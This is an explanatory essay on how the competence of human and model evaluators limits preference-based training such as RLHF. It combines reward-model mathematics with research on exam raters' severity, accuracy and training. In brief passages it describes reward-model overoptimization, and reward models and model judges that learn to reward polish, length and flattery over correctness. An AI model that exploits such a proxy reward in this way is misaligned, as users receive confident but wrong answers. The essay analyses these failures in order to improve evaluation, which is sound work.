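# How an evaluator's competence limits the preferences it can supply

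## How preference judgments become a training signal

Preference training methods adjust an AI system using comparisons between outputs. A person or another model picks the better of two outputs for the same request, and training then makes the system more likely to produce outputs like the one picked. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Developers of language models use RLHF to train for qualities they cannot write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or a fitting tone.

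The evaluator is the person or model whose judgments are used in training or testing. All of the procedure's information about quality comes from the evaluator's choices, so the result depends heavily on whether the evaluator can tell which output is better.

For example, a user tells a language model that a company using accrual accounting paid 12,000 dollars on 1 October for a year of insurance, and asks how much insurance expense to record for the year ending 31 December. Accrual accounting assigns a cost to the period it covers. Three of the twelve months fall in this year, so the expense is 3,000 dollars, and the other 9,000 is a prepayment on the balance sheet. The model produces two answers. Answer A explains in smooth, well-organized paragraphs that the company should record all 12,000 because it has spent the money. Answer B gives the correct figure, 3,000, in one terse line. An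 evaluator who doesn't know accrual accounting reads both and picks A because it is better written.

That choice becomes a preference label, stored as one row in a dataset. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, write the row as a prompt, two responses and a number that is 1 if the first response is better and 0 if the second is. Collection forms often ask for more detail. Lambert describes an early Anthropic form with an eight-point scale, from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other, but the developers still reduced the rating to a binary choice before training. An evaluator who barely leaned towards A and one who felt certain of it therefore leave the same record. The label also doesn't show that the winning answer is correct, because it only compares the two answers shown, and one of them wins even if both are wrong.

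### From labels to scores

Evaluators disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier choices, so the standard treatment makes the label a matter of probability. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives every output a hidden score r and turns the difference between two scores into a chance of winning:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB) / s))

The s is a noise scale. The larger it is, the less the labels respond to a difference in scores. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) write it out explicitly in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, but many presentations, including Lambert's, leave it out, which amounts to setting it to 1. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing, and a harsh marker and a lenient one can make identical choices.

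Suppose the evaluator's score for A is 2 and for B is 1. With a noise level of s = 1, the evaluator picks A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. A steadier evaluator with s = 0.5 picks A 88% of the time, and a noisier one with s = 2 picks it 62% of the time. As s grows, the probability approaches 50%.

Papers differ on what the score r represents. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* treats r as true quality, which suits a study of how much can be learned from a given number of labels. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) defines r as the unknown reward function that the annotator uses. The two definitions nearly coincide when the evaluator judges well, but they rank the answers in opposite orders for the evaluator in the accounting example. If r is true quality, the better answer wins more than half the time at any noise level,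 so no evaluator could prefer the wrong answer 73% of the time.

Cai and Li's model of evaluators has the same limit. They set the chance of a label for the first response at 1/2 + η(p − 1/2), where p is the share of the population that prefers it and η is the evaluator's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. Inattention moves this chance towards 1/2 but never past it. That is reasonable for studying users who click without reading, but it leaves out an evaluator who reads carefully and does not know the rule. To cover ignorance as well as carelessness, r has to mean the evaluator's score.

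Developers next fit a reward model, which predicts these scores for outputs no evaluator has seen. In the usual construction, as Lambert describes it, they take a language model and attach a small output layer that produces a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer. For each labeled pair they compute a loss, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry formula with s = 1. If the reward model gives the two answers equal scores, the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, and rises to 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss.

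If a hundred evaluators like the first one label the accounting pair with s = 1, about 73 choose A and 27 choose B. The average loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by log(73/27), which is almost exactly 1. This matches the gap the evaluators perceived, which favors the worse answer, and a thousand more labels from similar evaluators would only make the estimate more precise. With s = 2 the fitted gap would be 0.5, because labels alone cannot distinguish a small difference from noisy judgment. Real datasets seldom have a hundred labels for one pair, so the reward model pools many different pairs and learns to reward whatever the winning answers tend to have in common. If evaluators choose polished answers over more accurate ones often enough, the model learns to reward polish.

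### From scores to behavior

Developers can use the reward model without changing the language model. In best-of-N sampling, as Lambert explains it, the language model generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the system returns the first. Rejection sampling selects answers in a similar way, then trains the language model on them.

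During reinforcement learning, the language model repeatedly writes answers, the reward model scores them, and updates to the language model make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

Both methods move the model's outputs away from where they started. The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, one samples answers from the changed model, takes the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the changed model to its probability under the starting model, and averages the results. The divergence is zero when each answer is equally probable under both models, and it grows as the changed model favors answers the starting model would rarely give. Practitioners often call it "KL distance", as Lambert admits to having done, but it is not a true distance because swapping the two models changes the result.

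Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate the KL divergence for best-of-N as log N − (N − 1)/N. Choosing the best of 16 answers gives about 1.8, and choosing the best of 1,000 gives about 5.9. KL divergence is often used to measure optimization pressure, which is how far training or selection has pushed outputs towards the highest scores. It works for comparisons within one method but poorly for comparisons between methods, since Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning requires far more KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar effect.

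In reinforcement learning, developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to the KL divergence from the starting model times a weight, λ. Lambert shows that the ideal result of this training is a model in which each answer's probability is its starting probability times exp(reward/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

The accounting example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, and the starting model gives the correct answer, B, 80% of the time. The reward model scores A one point higher than B. With λ = 1, the share of wrong answers rises from 20% to 40%, at a KL divergence of about 0.1. With a weaker penalty, λ = 0.25, it rises to 93%, at a KL divergence of about 1.3, even though the evaluators favored the wrong answer only 73% of the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the general point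 that policy optimization can magnify errors that look minor at the reward-learning stage.

### Quality, judgment and prediction

"Score" has now referred to three different things that are easily confused. The first is the true quality of an output, by which B is better because the question asked for a figure and B has the right one. The second is the evaluator's judgment of that quality, which favors A. The third is the reward model's prediction of the evaluator's judgment, which is very accurate and so also favors A.

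An evaluator can misjudge how good an answer is, and a reward model can then mispredict the evaluator's judgment. The second error may occur because the model has too few labels to learn from, has too little capacity, or is given answers unlike any in its training data, even if an expert accountant supplied the labels. The evaluator's competence concerns the first error.

The usual checks do not detect that gap. A developer can measure reward-model accuracy, which Lambert calls "a proxy for a proxy" in *Lecture 8*, by holding back some labels and counting how many the reward model predicts. But the held-back labels come from the same evaluators, so a reward model that predicted all of them would score 100% and still rate A higher.

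Much of the experimental work deliberately leaves out the first gap, between what the evaluator prefers and what is actually better. To avoid the cost of human labels, Gao and colleagues replaced human evaluators with a large reward model, treated its scores, the gold reward, as the truth, and trained smaller reward models on its labels. Because the large model's preferences are right by definition, any shortfall must come from the smaller models' errors in predicting them. The well-known finding that gold reward first rises and then falls as optimization continues therefore shows the effect of these prediction errors, not of mistakes by the evaluator.

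### Who the evaluators are

Crowdworkers, people paid through online platforms to do short tasks, supplied many of the early labels and still supply some. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Sonnet 5 lists "preference selection" among their jobs. Companies also hire domain experts. According to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026), the startup Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and social workers, and has found part-time work for tens of thousands of such professionals at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Preference labels may be only part of the training data these experts produce.

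A model judge is a language model that compares answers at a fraction of the cost of human judges. Manning, the publisher of Lambert's textbook, describes human data in a chapter summary as high in noise and low in bias. However, Lambert lists several biases that preference data can pass on to the final model, such as a liking for length, flattery and answers that open well. Whether model judges can replace people is unsettled. Lambert calls the picture for preference data mixed, though academic studies find that the two perform comparably. How much of each goes into the latest commercial models is not public.

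Ordinary users are also evaluators whenever a chatbot shows them two replies and asks which they prefer. Cai and Li call users the best experts on responses to their own queries. This is plausible when users judge whether a reply gives them what they wanted, but much less so when they judge whether it is true, because someone who asks how to book an insurance premium usually doesn't know the answer.

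Some comparisons don't need an evaluator. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers can label the correct answer as chosen and the incorrect one as rejected. A reference figure of 3,000 dollars would settle the accounting pair in the same way, but most questions people ask an accountant have no reference figure.

### Competence at what?

Competence is how well an evaluator's judgments in a given domain track a stated criterion of quality. It depends on both the domain and the criterion. An experienced copy editor may be an excellent judge of explanatory prose and a poor judge of accruals. If answer A explains an accrual more clearly but answer B gets the accounting right, the editor's label for A is correct when the criterion is clarity and wrong when the criterion is which answer the company should act on. A credential or twenty years in a profession may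 be evidence of competence, but it is not the same as competence.

Sometimes there is no agreed criterion for judging outputs. In his lecture, Lambert presents two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different models, and asks which is better. He says developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer. It is hard to see what would make someone an incompetent judge of these poems. One response is to treat the population as the standard, so that the target of training is the share of people who prefer each poem. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes reward learning this way, as approximating population preference probabilities. Evaluators then resemble voters more than examiners. A sample of them can be unrepresentative, and a careless one can misreport a preference, but nobody's taste is mistaken. The alternative is to adopt a standard, such as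 that of poetry editors. Evaluators can then be more or less competent, but only relative to the standard somebody chose.

Even when a score is meant only to represent an evaluator's preferences, a single number may not capture them. Lambert notes that preferences drift during labeling, depend on how the question is framed, and can be cyclic. Bradley-Terry scores cannot represent a person who prefers poem A to poem B, B to C, and C to A.

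Most real comparisons mix the two situations. The accounting answers differ in correctness, where a criterion exists, and in style, where it largely doesn't, but the label records only one overall choice. Whoever writes the evaluators' instructions has to decide how heavily to weigh good prose against a wrong figure. Until they do, nobody can say which evaluators are competent to apply those instructions.

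## What evaluator competence consists of

Language testers had to work out what makes a good judge of open-ended work long before anyone trained an AI system on preferences. An essay in a foreign-language exam has no answer key, so a candidate's grade depends partly on who reads it. Language-testing researchers therefore assess the raters as well as the candidates.

A rater's competence can be split into several parts. Severity is the rater's tendency to give low or high scores. Consistency is how similarly the rater judges each time. Accuracy is how often the rater's judgments match an independent standard, such as an expert's marks. A good rater also uses the right criteria and gives each the weight that the scoring guide intends. One person can be strong in some of these and weak in others, and a fault that distorts an exam grade may not distort a preference label.

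### The many-facet Rasch model

The field's standard tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which J. M. Linacre set out in 1989. A facet is any part of the testing situation that shifts scores systematically, such as the candidate, the task or the rater. The model adds and subtracts the facets to predict a grade:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = ability − task difficulty − rater severity − step threshold

P_k is the probability that the rater gives grade k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the grade just below. Ability is the candidate's proficiency. Task difficulty is how hard it is to score well on the task or scoring criterion. Rater severity is how much the rater lowers every candidate's odds of the higher grade. The step threshold is how hard it is to get from grade k−1 to grade k, so a scale with four grades has three thresholds. Every term is measured in logits, which are units of log odds, so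 a candidate who is assigned a rater one logit more severe needs one logit more ability to have the same chance of a given grade.

A candidate with an ability of 1.0 takes a pass/fail exam, which has a single step, with task difficulty and the threshold both set to zero. If the rater's severity is 0.5, the log odds of a pass are 0.5 and the probability is 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or 0.62. If the rater's severity is −0.5, the log odds are 1.5 and the probability is 0.82. The two raters may agree completely about which candidates write better and differ only in the standard they require for a pass.

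Thomas Eckes used the model in *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments* (2005) to study raters of TestDaF, a test that foreign students take to enter German universities. He analyzed one worldwide sitting with about 1,350 candidates. The raters were all experienced teachers or specialists, and the test's organizers had selected, trained and monitored them. Even so, the severities of the 29 writing raters spanned 4.26 logits, about a third of the spread among the candidates. This means the most lenient rater's odds of giving the higher of two adjacent grades were about 70 times the most severe rater's. The severities of the 31 speaking raters spanned 2.85 logits.

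Software that has estimated every term can also calculate a fair score, the score a candidate would have received from a rater of average severity. The calculation works only if shared candidates link the raters, either directly or through other raters. When Eckes replaced the raw scores with fair ones, 13.5% of candidates changed level in writing and 17.1% in speaking.

### Consistency and the use of criteria

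Severity is easy to correct if it is stable. To check whether it is, researchers take the difference between each score a rater gave and the score the model predicts for that rater, square it, and divide by the predicted variance. In the pass/fail example, the lenient rater has an 82% chance of passing the candidate, so an unsurprising pass contributes 0.22, while a fail contributes 4.48. Weighted by their probabilities, these values average 1, so a rater who gives surprising scores as often as the model predicts has a fit statistic of about 1.

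A higher value means erratic scoring. A lower value means the scores vary less than they should, perhaps because the rater avoids the ends of the scale or copies a colleague. The plain average, called outfit, is sensitive to a few highly unexpected scores. Another version, infit, weights each judgment by its expected variance, so it responds more to a consistent pattern of unexpected scores. By a common rule of thumb, values from 0.5 to 1.5 are acceptable, and all the writing raters in the 2005 study fell within that range.

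A good fit statistic is weak evidence of competence. The model adjusts for severity, so a very harsh rater can fit perfectly. It also estimates candidates' abilities from the raters' scores, so if the whole panel rewards long words, candidates who use them get high ability estimates and no rater shows misfit.

The same raters looked less steady when Eckes checked them criterion by criterion. They scored each essay on overall impression, treatment of the task and language. Scores were significantly harsher or more lenient than the model predicted in 37.9% of the combinations of a rater and a criterion, against 3.6% of the combinations of a rater and a candidate. Part of the difference comes from sample size, because a rater-criterion combination pools about 90 scores and a rater-candidate combination only three. But more than a third is a large share for trained specialists using three criteria.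 The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a guide that Eckes wrote for language examiners, describes further work in which experienced raters fell into types, with some concentrating on vocabulary and syntax and others giving more weight to correctness or fluency.

Raters can also fail to judge criteria separately. In the halo effect, a general impression of the work, or one striking feature, shifts the scores on all criteria towards it. An evaluator who finds an explanation of accruals very clear may also give it a higher score for accuracy.

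### Accuracy as a separate quantity

Measuring raters' accuracy requires a standard to compare them with. *Rater-Mediated Listening Assessment* (Eckes, 2020) used an expert who had helped write the marking manual and had trained the other raters. Nine raters and the expert marked 200 candidates' answers to 15 short listening questions as correct or incorrect. Eckes then fitted two models to the marks. The first estimated severity in the usual way. The second used marks recoded as 1 if they matched the expert's and 0 if they did not, and estimated how likely each rater was to agree with the expert.

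The raters matched the expert 92.8% of the time. Their severities spanned only about 0.3 logits, far less than for essays, probably because the marking guide listed the correct answers and left less to judgment. The raters still differed by statistically significant amounts in both severity and accuracy, and the two did not always go together. Raters 3 and 9 had the same severity, 0.19 logits above the expert's, yet Rater 9 was the most accurate of the nine, at 95%, and Rater 3 was the least, at 92%. Both accepted about 54% of the answers, so comparing their average marks would not reveal that Rater 3 more often accepted wrong answers or rejected correct ones.

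Accuracy here means agreement with one expert, so a rater who avoids one of the expert's mistakes gets a lower score. This matters a great deal on questions where experts disagree, but little on questions like a library's opening hours.

### What carries over to pairs

Exam raters usually score one piece of work at a time, whereas preference training asks which of two outputs is better. To see what difference this makes, suppose one rater passes or fails outputs A and B separately, and keep only the cases where exactly one of them passes. Let qA and qB be the qualities of the outputs, in place of the candidates' abilities. The rater's odds of passing A are e^(qA − severity), and the odds of passing B are e^(qB − severity). Dividing one by the other shows how much more likely the rater is to pass only A than to pass only B:

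e^(qA − severity) / e^(qB − severity) = e^(qA − qB)

Severity cancels out, and task difficulty would too, since both outputs answer the same request. This leaves the Bradley-Terry model with a noise scale of 1. Suppose A has quality 1.0 and B has quality 0. The rater of severity 0.5 passes A but not B 39% of the time, and B but not A 14% of the time. For the rater of severity −0.5, these figures are 31% and 11%. With both raters, A wins 73% of the cases where only one output passes.

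The differences in harshness that cancel out in a comparison can be very large. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 language models scored 977 Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most lenient judges' average scores differed by 219 points. Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, because correlation, like a pairwise choice, is unaffected by a constant offset. A developer who needed only rankings would have had little reason to prefer the lenient judges to the harsh ones.

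Severity cancels only if the evaluator is equally severe towards both outputs. Sunkavalli checked this on four sets of English essays. On two of them the judges were clearly harsher towards better essays, and on one they were harsher towards worse essays. Mild harshness towards good work narrows the gap between A and B without changing their order, so it acts like extra noise. Harshness towards a particular kind of output can change the order. If an evaluator is 1.5 logits more severe towards terse answers, a terse answer that is one logit better than a longer one will usually lose.

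Inconsistency does not cancel in a comparison either. If an evaluator's impressions of two outputs vary independently, the difference between the impressions varies about 1.4 times as much as either one alone, which amounts to a larger noise scale.

Comparing two answers doesn't correct for a wrong weighting of criteria. In the insurance premium example, suppose the polished but wrong answer A scores 1 out of 10 for accuracy and 9 for prose, while the terse, correct answer B scores 10 and 4. If the instructions give accuracy 80% of the weight and prose 20%, B wins by 8.8 to 2.6. An evaluator who reverses those weights prefers A by 7.4 to 5.2. If the evaluator is also severe and takes two points off both totals, A still leads by 2.2. An evaluator who can't tell whether the accounting is right has a similar problem, because they have no usable accuracy score to weight, however much weight the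 instructions give it.

### When severity comes back

Developers sometimes build preference pairs from separate scores, labeling the higher-scoring output as better. If different raters supplied the scores, differences in their severity no longer cancel out. In the 2005 TestDaF study, candidate 504 had a raw writing score of 4.50 and candidate 813 had 4.33, so a label based on raw scores would favor 504. But two of the more lenient raters had scored 504, while the most severe rater on the panel and another of above-average severity had scored 813. The fair scores, which adjust for rater severity, were 4.03 for 504 and 4.65 for 813, reversing the order.

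Updating a model judge can change how it scores. When Sunkavalli switched from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, scores for the same essays fell by 133 points on average. If a developer scored one output before such an update and the other after it, the label could depend more on when the outputs were scored than on their quality.

Severity also matters whenever a developer keeps only outputs above a fixed score. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of the sample consisted of essays that the human reference passed but one of the harsher judges failed. Calibrating the judge on 100 human-scored essays cut that share to 10%. Another 16% of the sample now passed when it should have failed, because calibration removes a judge's average offset but not its mistakes about particular essays.

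### Agreement without accuracy

Evaluators can agree with one another and still be inaccurate, so checking for agreement, as developers without an independent criterion often do, can mislead. The Council of Europe guide gives an example of this problem, which Eckes calls the agreement–accuracy paradox. In a group of 18 raters, Raters 13 and 16 gave the same final level to 60% of the essays they shared, one of the best results in the group, and their scores had a correlation of 0.84. They agreed because they were the two most severe raters, both marking far below everyone else.

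When evaluators compare answers in pairs, shared severity would do no harm, but a shared misconception would. Suppose three evaluators each compare a pair of answers to each of five accounting questions, and all three believe that an expense is whatever the company paid this year. This belief gives the right answer on two questions, about supplies that the company bought and used up within the year, and the wrong answer on the other three, about payments made in advance. The evaluators agree on every pair and would make the same choices again next week, so their agreement and consistency are 100%, but their accuracy is 40%. An accountant who judged all five pairs correctly would disagree with the group on three, and a quality check that removed outliers would remove the accountant. High agreement can't be used to put a limit on how often evaluators are wrong unless something is known about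 how their mistakes are related.

Model judges can also agree with one another without measuring soundly. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) asked nine language models to rate social media comments on ten questions about hate speech, most with five possible answers. The models agreed well on whether a comment called for violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. On a working scale, each successive answer should require a more hateful comment than the one before, but the step thresholds for that question were out of order. The models still ranked the comments by overall hatefulness much as human raters did, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so the fault affects the meaning of individual scores more than the order of the comments.

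### Reliability and validity in model judges

Measurement theorists treat random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue that research on model judges has concentrated on reliability, for example by testing whether a judge gives the same verdict twice or after a small change to the prompt. Such tests can detect inconsistency, but a judge that always prefers the more polished answer would pass them.

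Sunkavalli found that one or two calls to each judge were enough to give a highly repeatable essay score. Yet on three of four English essay sets, even the best judge's error against trained human raters was larger than the typical gap between two such raters. Averaging more calls would have estimated the judge's average score more precisely without moving that average closer to the human scores.

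Some reliability statistics do not describe the judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) constructed 210 short answers to science questions and decided which of the ten claims on each answer's checklist it would contain, so the correct verdicts were known in advance. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each claim was present, and 180 of its outputs were in a usable form.

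Zhu calculated KR-20, a traditional statistic for how consistent the items on a test are with one another. It came to 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A perfect judge would also have scored 0.52, so this mediocre figure can't be taken as the judge's reliability. KR-20 depends mainly on how much the answers differ from one another. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at its measured 4.7%, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only how much the answers differed.

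The dependability index, another borrowed statistic, is easily mistaken for the probability of a correct pass/fail decision. With a pass mark of five claims, the judge made the right decision on 92.8% of answers, but the index was 0.60. For the error-free verdicts, the index was 0.54. Zhu found one published paper that already rules out models as judges when their reliability is below 0.7, although reliability also depends on the samples being scored.

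Comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct ones showed, as KR-20 could not, that the judge accepted 10.4% of the claims that were absent and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Almost all of its mistakes were therefore false acceptances. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 mistakes. These error rates come from one model on an artificial task in which the claims appeared word for word, and they would probably be higher on realistic answers.

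The usual evidence for a judge's validity is its correlation with human scores. Chehbouni and colleagues accept this as some evidence, but object that the human scores may be poor measures. Researchers often define criteria such as fluency vaguely, and different papers give model judges different definitions and scales for the same benchmark. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite findings that judges substitute their own interpretation of a criterion or confuse one criterion with another. A judge that copies evaluators who reward polish can correlate well with their scores, just as a reward model can predict their held-out labels.

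An overall correlation can also hide weakness on a particular criterion. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 small open-weight models with human raters on 1,600 news summaries. The study fitted a many-facet Rasch model to each group and called a case hard when the group's scores differed more than usual from the Rasch model's predictions. Among expert raters and the larger models, the rank correlation between the two groups was 0.69 for quality estimates but only 0.09 for patterns of hard cases. In the full comparison, 75% of judgments about whether a summary was faithful to its source were hard for the models, against 51% for the humans. For judgments about coherence, 35% were hard for the models and 57% for the humans. Hardness here measures instability, not error, but the results suggest that evidence that a judge is competent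 on one criterion should not count as evidence on another.

To validate a judge, a developer therefore needs correct verdicts for each criterion and domain in which the judge will work. Zhu could supply these verdicts by constructing the answers, but in accounting or medicine, someone has to be competent enough to write the verdicts.

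## How much expertise language-test raters need

Expert raters of language tests usually have a strong command of the language, teaching experience, training on the test's scoring guide and years of practice. Testing organizations want to know which of these matter, because a large exam can need hundreds of raters and experienced teachers are scarce. Researchers have therefore compared groups of raters who have some of these qualifications but not others. Most have found that newcomers come close to experienced raters after a little training. However, nearly all the newcomers already knew the language well, so the results may not apply to an evaluator who doesn't know the subject.

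### Training and screening

Attali (2016), in *A comparison of newly-trained and experienced raters on a standardized writing assessment*, tested how well people with little or no rating experience could score essays after one training session, which took 32 minutes on average. Attali recruited 48 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All lived in the United States and spoke English as their first language, and about two-thirds had at least a bachelor's degree. During the session, each person scored 20 essays from a college-level writing test on a scale from 1 to 6 and saw the correct score after each one. The correct scores were averages of the scores given by 16 experienced raters, who had each been scoring such essays for at least nine months.

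The session was also an entrance test. Trainees earned three points for each score that matched the reference and one point for each that was off by one, and they needed 38 of the 60 possible points to pass. Eighteen passed, and 14 of them then scored 100 more essays without feedback.

These 14 newcomers' scores had a median correlation of 0.77 with the reference scores, compared with 0.88 for the experienced raters. That comparison favors the experienced raters a little, because their scores went into the reference. Attali also found no significant difference between the two groups in how well their scores matched the examinees' results on a test of reading and verbal reasoning, but with only 14 newcomers and 16 experienced raters, a modest difference could easily go undetected.

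Attali then divided the variation in each group's scores into parts. Differences between the essays accounted for similar shares, 62% among the newcomers and 64% among the experienced raters. Differences in severity between raters accounted for 5% among the newcomers and 10% among the experienced raters, while the leftover variation, which includes inconsistency, accounted for 34% and 27%. When a test reports scores, the newcomers' smaller differences in severity nearly make up for their greater inconsistency. This advantage disappears in pairwise comparisons, because a rater's constant severity affects both essays equally.

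After differences in rater severity are removed, differences between essays account for 65% of the remaining variation in newcomers' scores and 70% in experienced raters' scores. If the rest is random error, the average score from four newcomers would rank essays about as reliably as the average from three experienced raters. The difference is real, but a developer could make it up inexpensively by adding a newcomer.

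The experiment can't show how much the newcomers learned in their half hour, because no group scored essays without feedback. The people who passed may have been good judges already. Attali thinks they did learn something, though probably not the scoring guide, since trainees spent less than five minutes on the written materials before they started. In a 1961 experiment that Attali describes, 53 readers from several professions scored 300 essays on a nine-point scale with no training, and 94% of the essays received at least seven different scores. None of Attali's 100 essays received more than three different scores from the newcomers. Attali's study had fewer raters and a shorter scale, which explains part of the contrast, but the feedback plausibly also taught trainees the boundaries between scores such as 3 and 4.

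Trainees also differed widely in how well they could tell better essays from worse ones, and the entrance test detected this. Even among the 14 who passed and finished, points earned in training had a correlation of 0.73 with later accuracy. The median correlation with the reference scores was 0.82 for the seven trainees with the most points and 0.74 for the seven with the fewest. Trainees who reported more grading experience earned somewhat more points, but the trend was not statistically significant. Half an hour of scoring with known answers was therefore more informative than asking trainees about their experience.

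In *The influence of training and experience on rater performance in scoring spoken language* (Davis, 2016), twenty experienced English teachers scored recordings from the speaking section of the TOEFL iBT, an English test for non-native speakers. They each scored 100 recordings in each of four sessions, one before training and three after it. In the first session they had sample recordings with scores but no scoring guide, yet their severity and consistency met the usual standard for tests in actual use.

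The teachers then studied the scoring guide, reviewed samples with explanations and practiced with feedback. Afterwards they agreed more with one another and with the reference scores. Over the remaining sessions their consistency hardly changed, but their accuracy kept rising. Someone checking only consistency would have approved these teachers before training and missed most of what they gained from it.

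The most accurate teachers consulted the sample recordings more often and took longer to decide. Consulting the samples may have made them more accurate, or careful people may both check samples more often and score more accurately. Davis also asked raters to describe their thinking, as reported in a longer account of the project, *Rater Expertise in a Second Language Speaking Assessment*. The more and less proficient raters mentioned features of the language about equally often, so an evaluator's explanation may be a poor guide to whether the score is right.

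### What experience adds

Three more sessions did little to improve the consistency of Davis's teachers, but they were already experienced teachers. *The Investigation of Rater Expertise in Oral Language Proficiency Assessment* (Bijani, 2018) compared ten new and ten experienced raters, all teachers of English in Iran. The new raters had at most two years of rating experience and five of teaching. Both groups scored the speech of 100 students, took part in training, and then scored 100 other students. The table gives their results, with severity and fit estimated by the many-facet Rasch model.

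| | New raters, before | New raters, after | Experienced raters, before | Experienced raters, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity in logits | −0.68 | −0.10 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Infit (1 is ideal) | 1.30 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correlation with the other raters | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The new raters started more lenient and erratic, but they ended with a higher correlation with their colleagues than the experienced raters had. Bijani concludes that organizations have no reason to exclude inexperienced raters, and should spend money on training instead of on experienced raters.

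The numbers support a weaker conclusion because the correlation in the last row measures agreement, and without reference scores Bijani could not test whether the new raters had become more accurate. The training also included individual warnings to raters whose scores were unusually harsh, lenient or erratic. These push raters towards the group's habits, whether or not those habits are sound.

Choi and Wolfe (2020), in *The Impact of Operational Scoring Experience and Additional Mentored Training*, found that new raters became more accurate on average as they scored more essays, though the pattern varied among raters. An extra session with a mentor raised accuracy by about 6% on calibration essays, which have known scores and are used to check whether a rater is ready to work. The gain was smaller on monitoring essays, which supervisors mix into the real work. Choi and Wolfe attribute the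 difference to the calibration check, which had already stopped some inaccurate raters from reaching the monitoring essays. Data from working raters can therefore understate how much training helps people in general.

Improvement may not be steady either. *How do raters learn to rate?* (2022) followed 30 novices through four rounds of a semester-long certification program for an English writing test at a US university. Their performance developed in three stages, which the study compares to learning a language and associates with a U-shaped learning curve, in which performance gets worse for a time before it recovers. An organization that tests its raters only once could test them during the dip or just before it.

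The longest record comes from a Finnish speaking test. Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou (2024), in *All types of experience are equal, but some are more equal*, analyzed data from 2009 to 2019 on 104 raters and 59,899 examinees. Raters became slightly more lenient as they gained experience, and those who skipped rating sessions were more likely to be inconsistent. The breaks may not have caused the inconsistency, since raters who skip sessions may be less committed in other ways.

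*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) had 1,329 raters, more than any of these other studies. It used records from a program that tests schoolchildren's English in the United States. Supervisors had added answers already scored by experts to the raters' normal work, which gave 644,670 scores to compare with the experts'. Experience, level of degree and current work as a teacher did not predict how far a rater's scores fell from the expert ones. Performance on the qualifying test did, but only slightly. Raters who had missed an expert score by two points while qualifying, on a scale from 0 to 2, later had an average error about 0.02 points larger, which is about an eighth of the 0.16-point average for all raters.

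Han reached a different result in *Investigating the Combined Effects of Rater Expertise, Working Memory Capacity, and Cognitive Functionality*. Ninety volunteers from US universities and a British testing organization scored 27 recordings from an English speaking test. Han surveyed the raters about their relevant knowledge and experience and combined their answers into one expertise score, which significantly predicted accuracy. Working memory did not, perhaps because the raters could replay the recordings and keep the scoring guide in view.

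The effect of expertise was small. Han suggests this is because the survey measured general experience with assessment rather than knowledge of this particular test. The contrast with the 1,329 American raters may also arise because Han's volunteers probably varied more in expertise than the American raters, who had all passed the same program's qualifying test. Wider variation makes any effect of expertise easier to find.

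### Knowledge of the language and the subject

Researchers have studied raters' training more than their skill. As recently as 2017, Nemati, Alavi and colleagues wrote in *Teachers' writing proficiency and assessment ability* that nobody had rigorously investigated how well language teachers write and assess writing, or how this affects their teaching. The evidence about which languages raters know is better, and it shows that extra language knowledge can make a rater less neutral.

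In *The Relationship Between Raters' Prior Language Study and the Evaluation*, Winke, Gass and Myford (2011) gave 107 raters four hours of training and had them score English speech by native speakers of Chinese, Korean and Spanish. Most of the raters had studied one of those languages. Those who had studied Spanish were significantly more lenient towards Spanish speakers, and those who had studied Chinese were more lenient towards Chinese speakers.

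One possible reason is that people who have studied Spanish find a Spanish accent easier to understand. Their scores are too high if the test is supposed to measure how easily an ordinary listener can follow the speaker. If it is supposed to measure command of grammar and vocabulary, they may be more accurate than a rater who misses many of the words. In a pairwise comparison, their leniency would favor a Spanish speaker over a Korean one.

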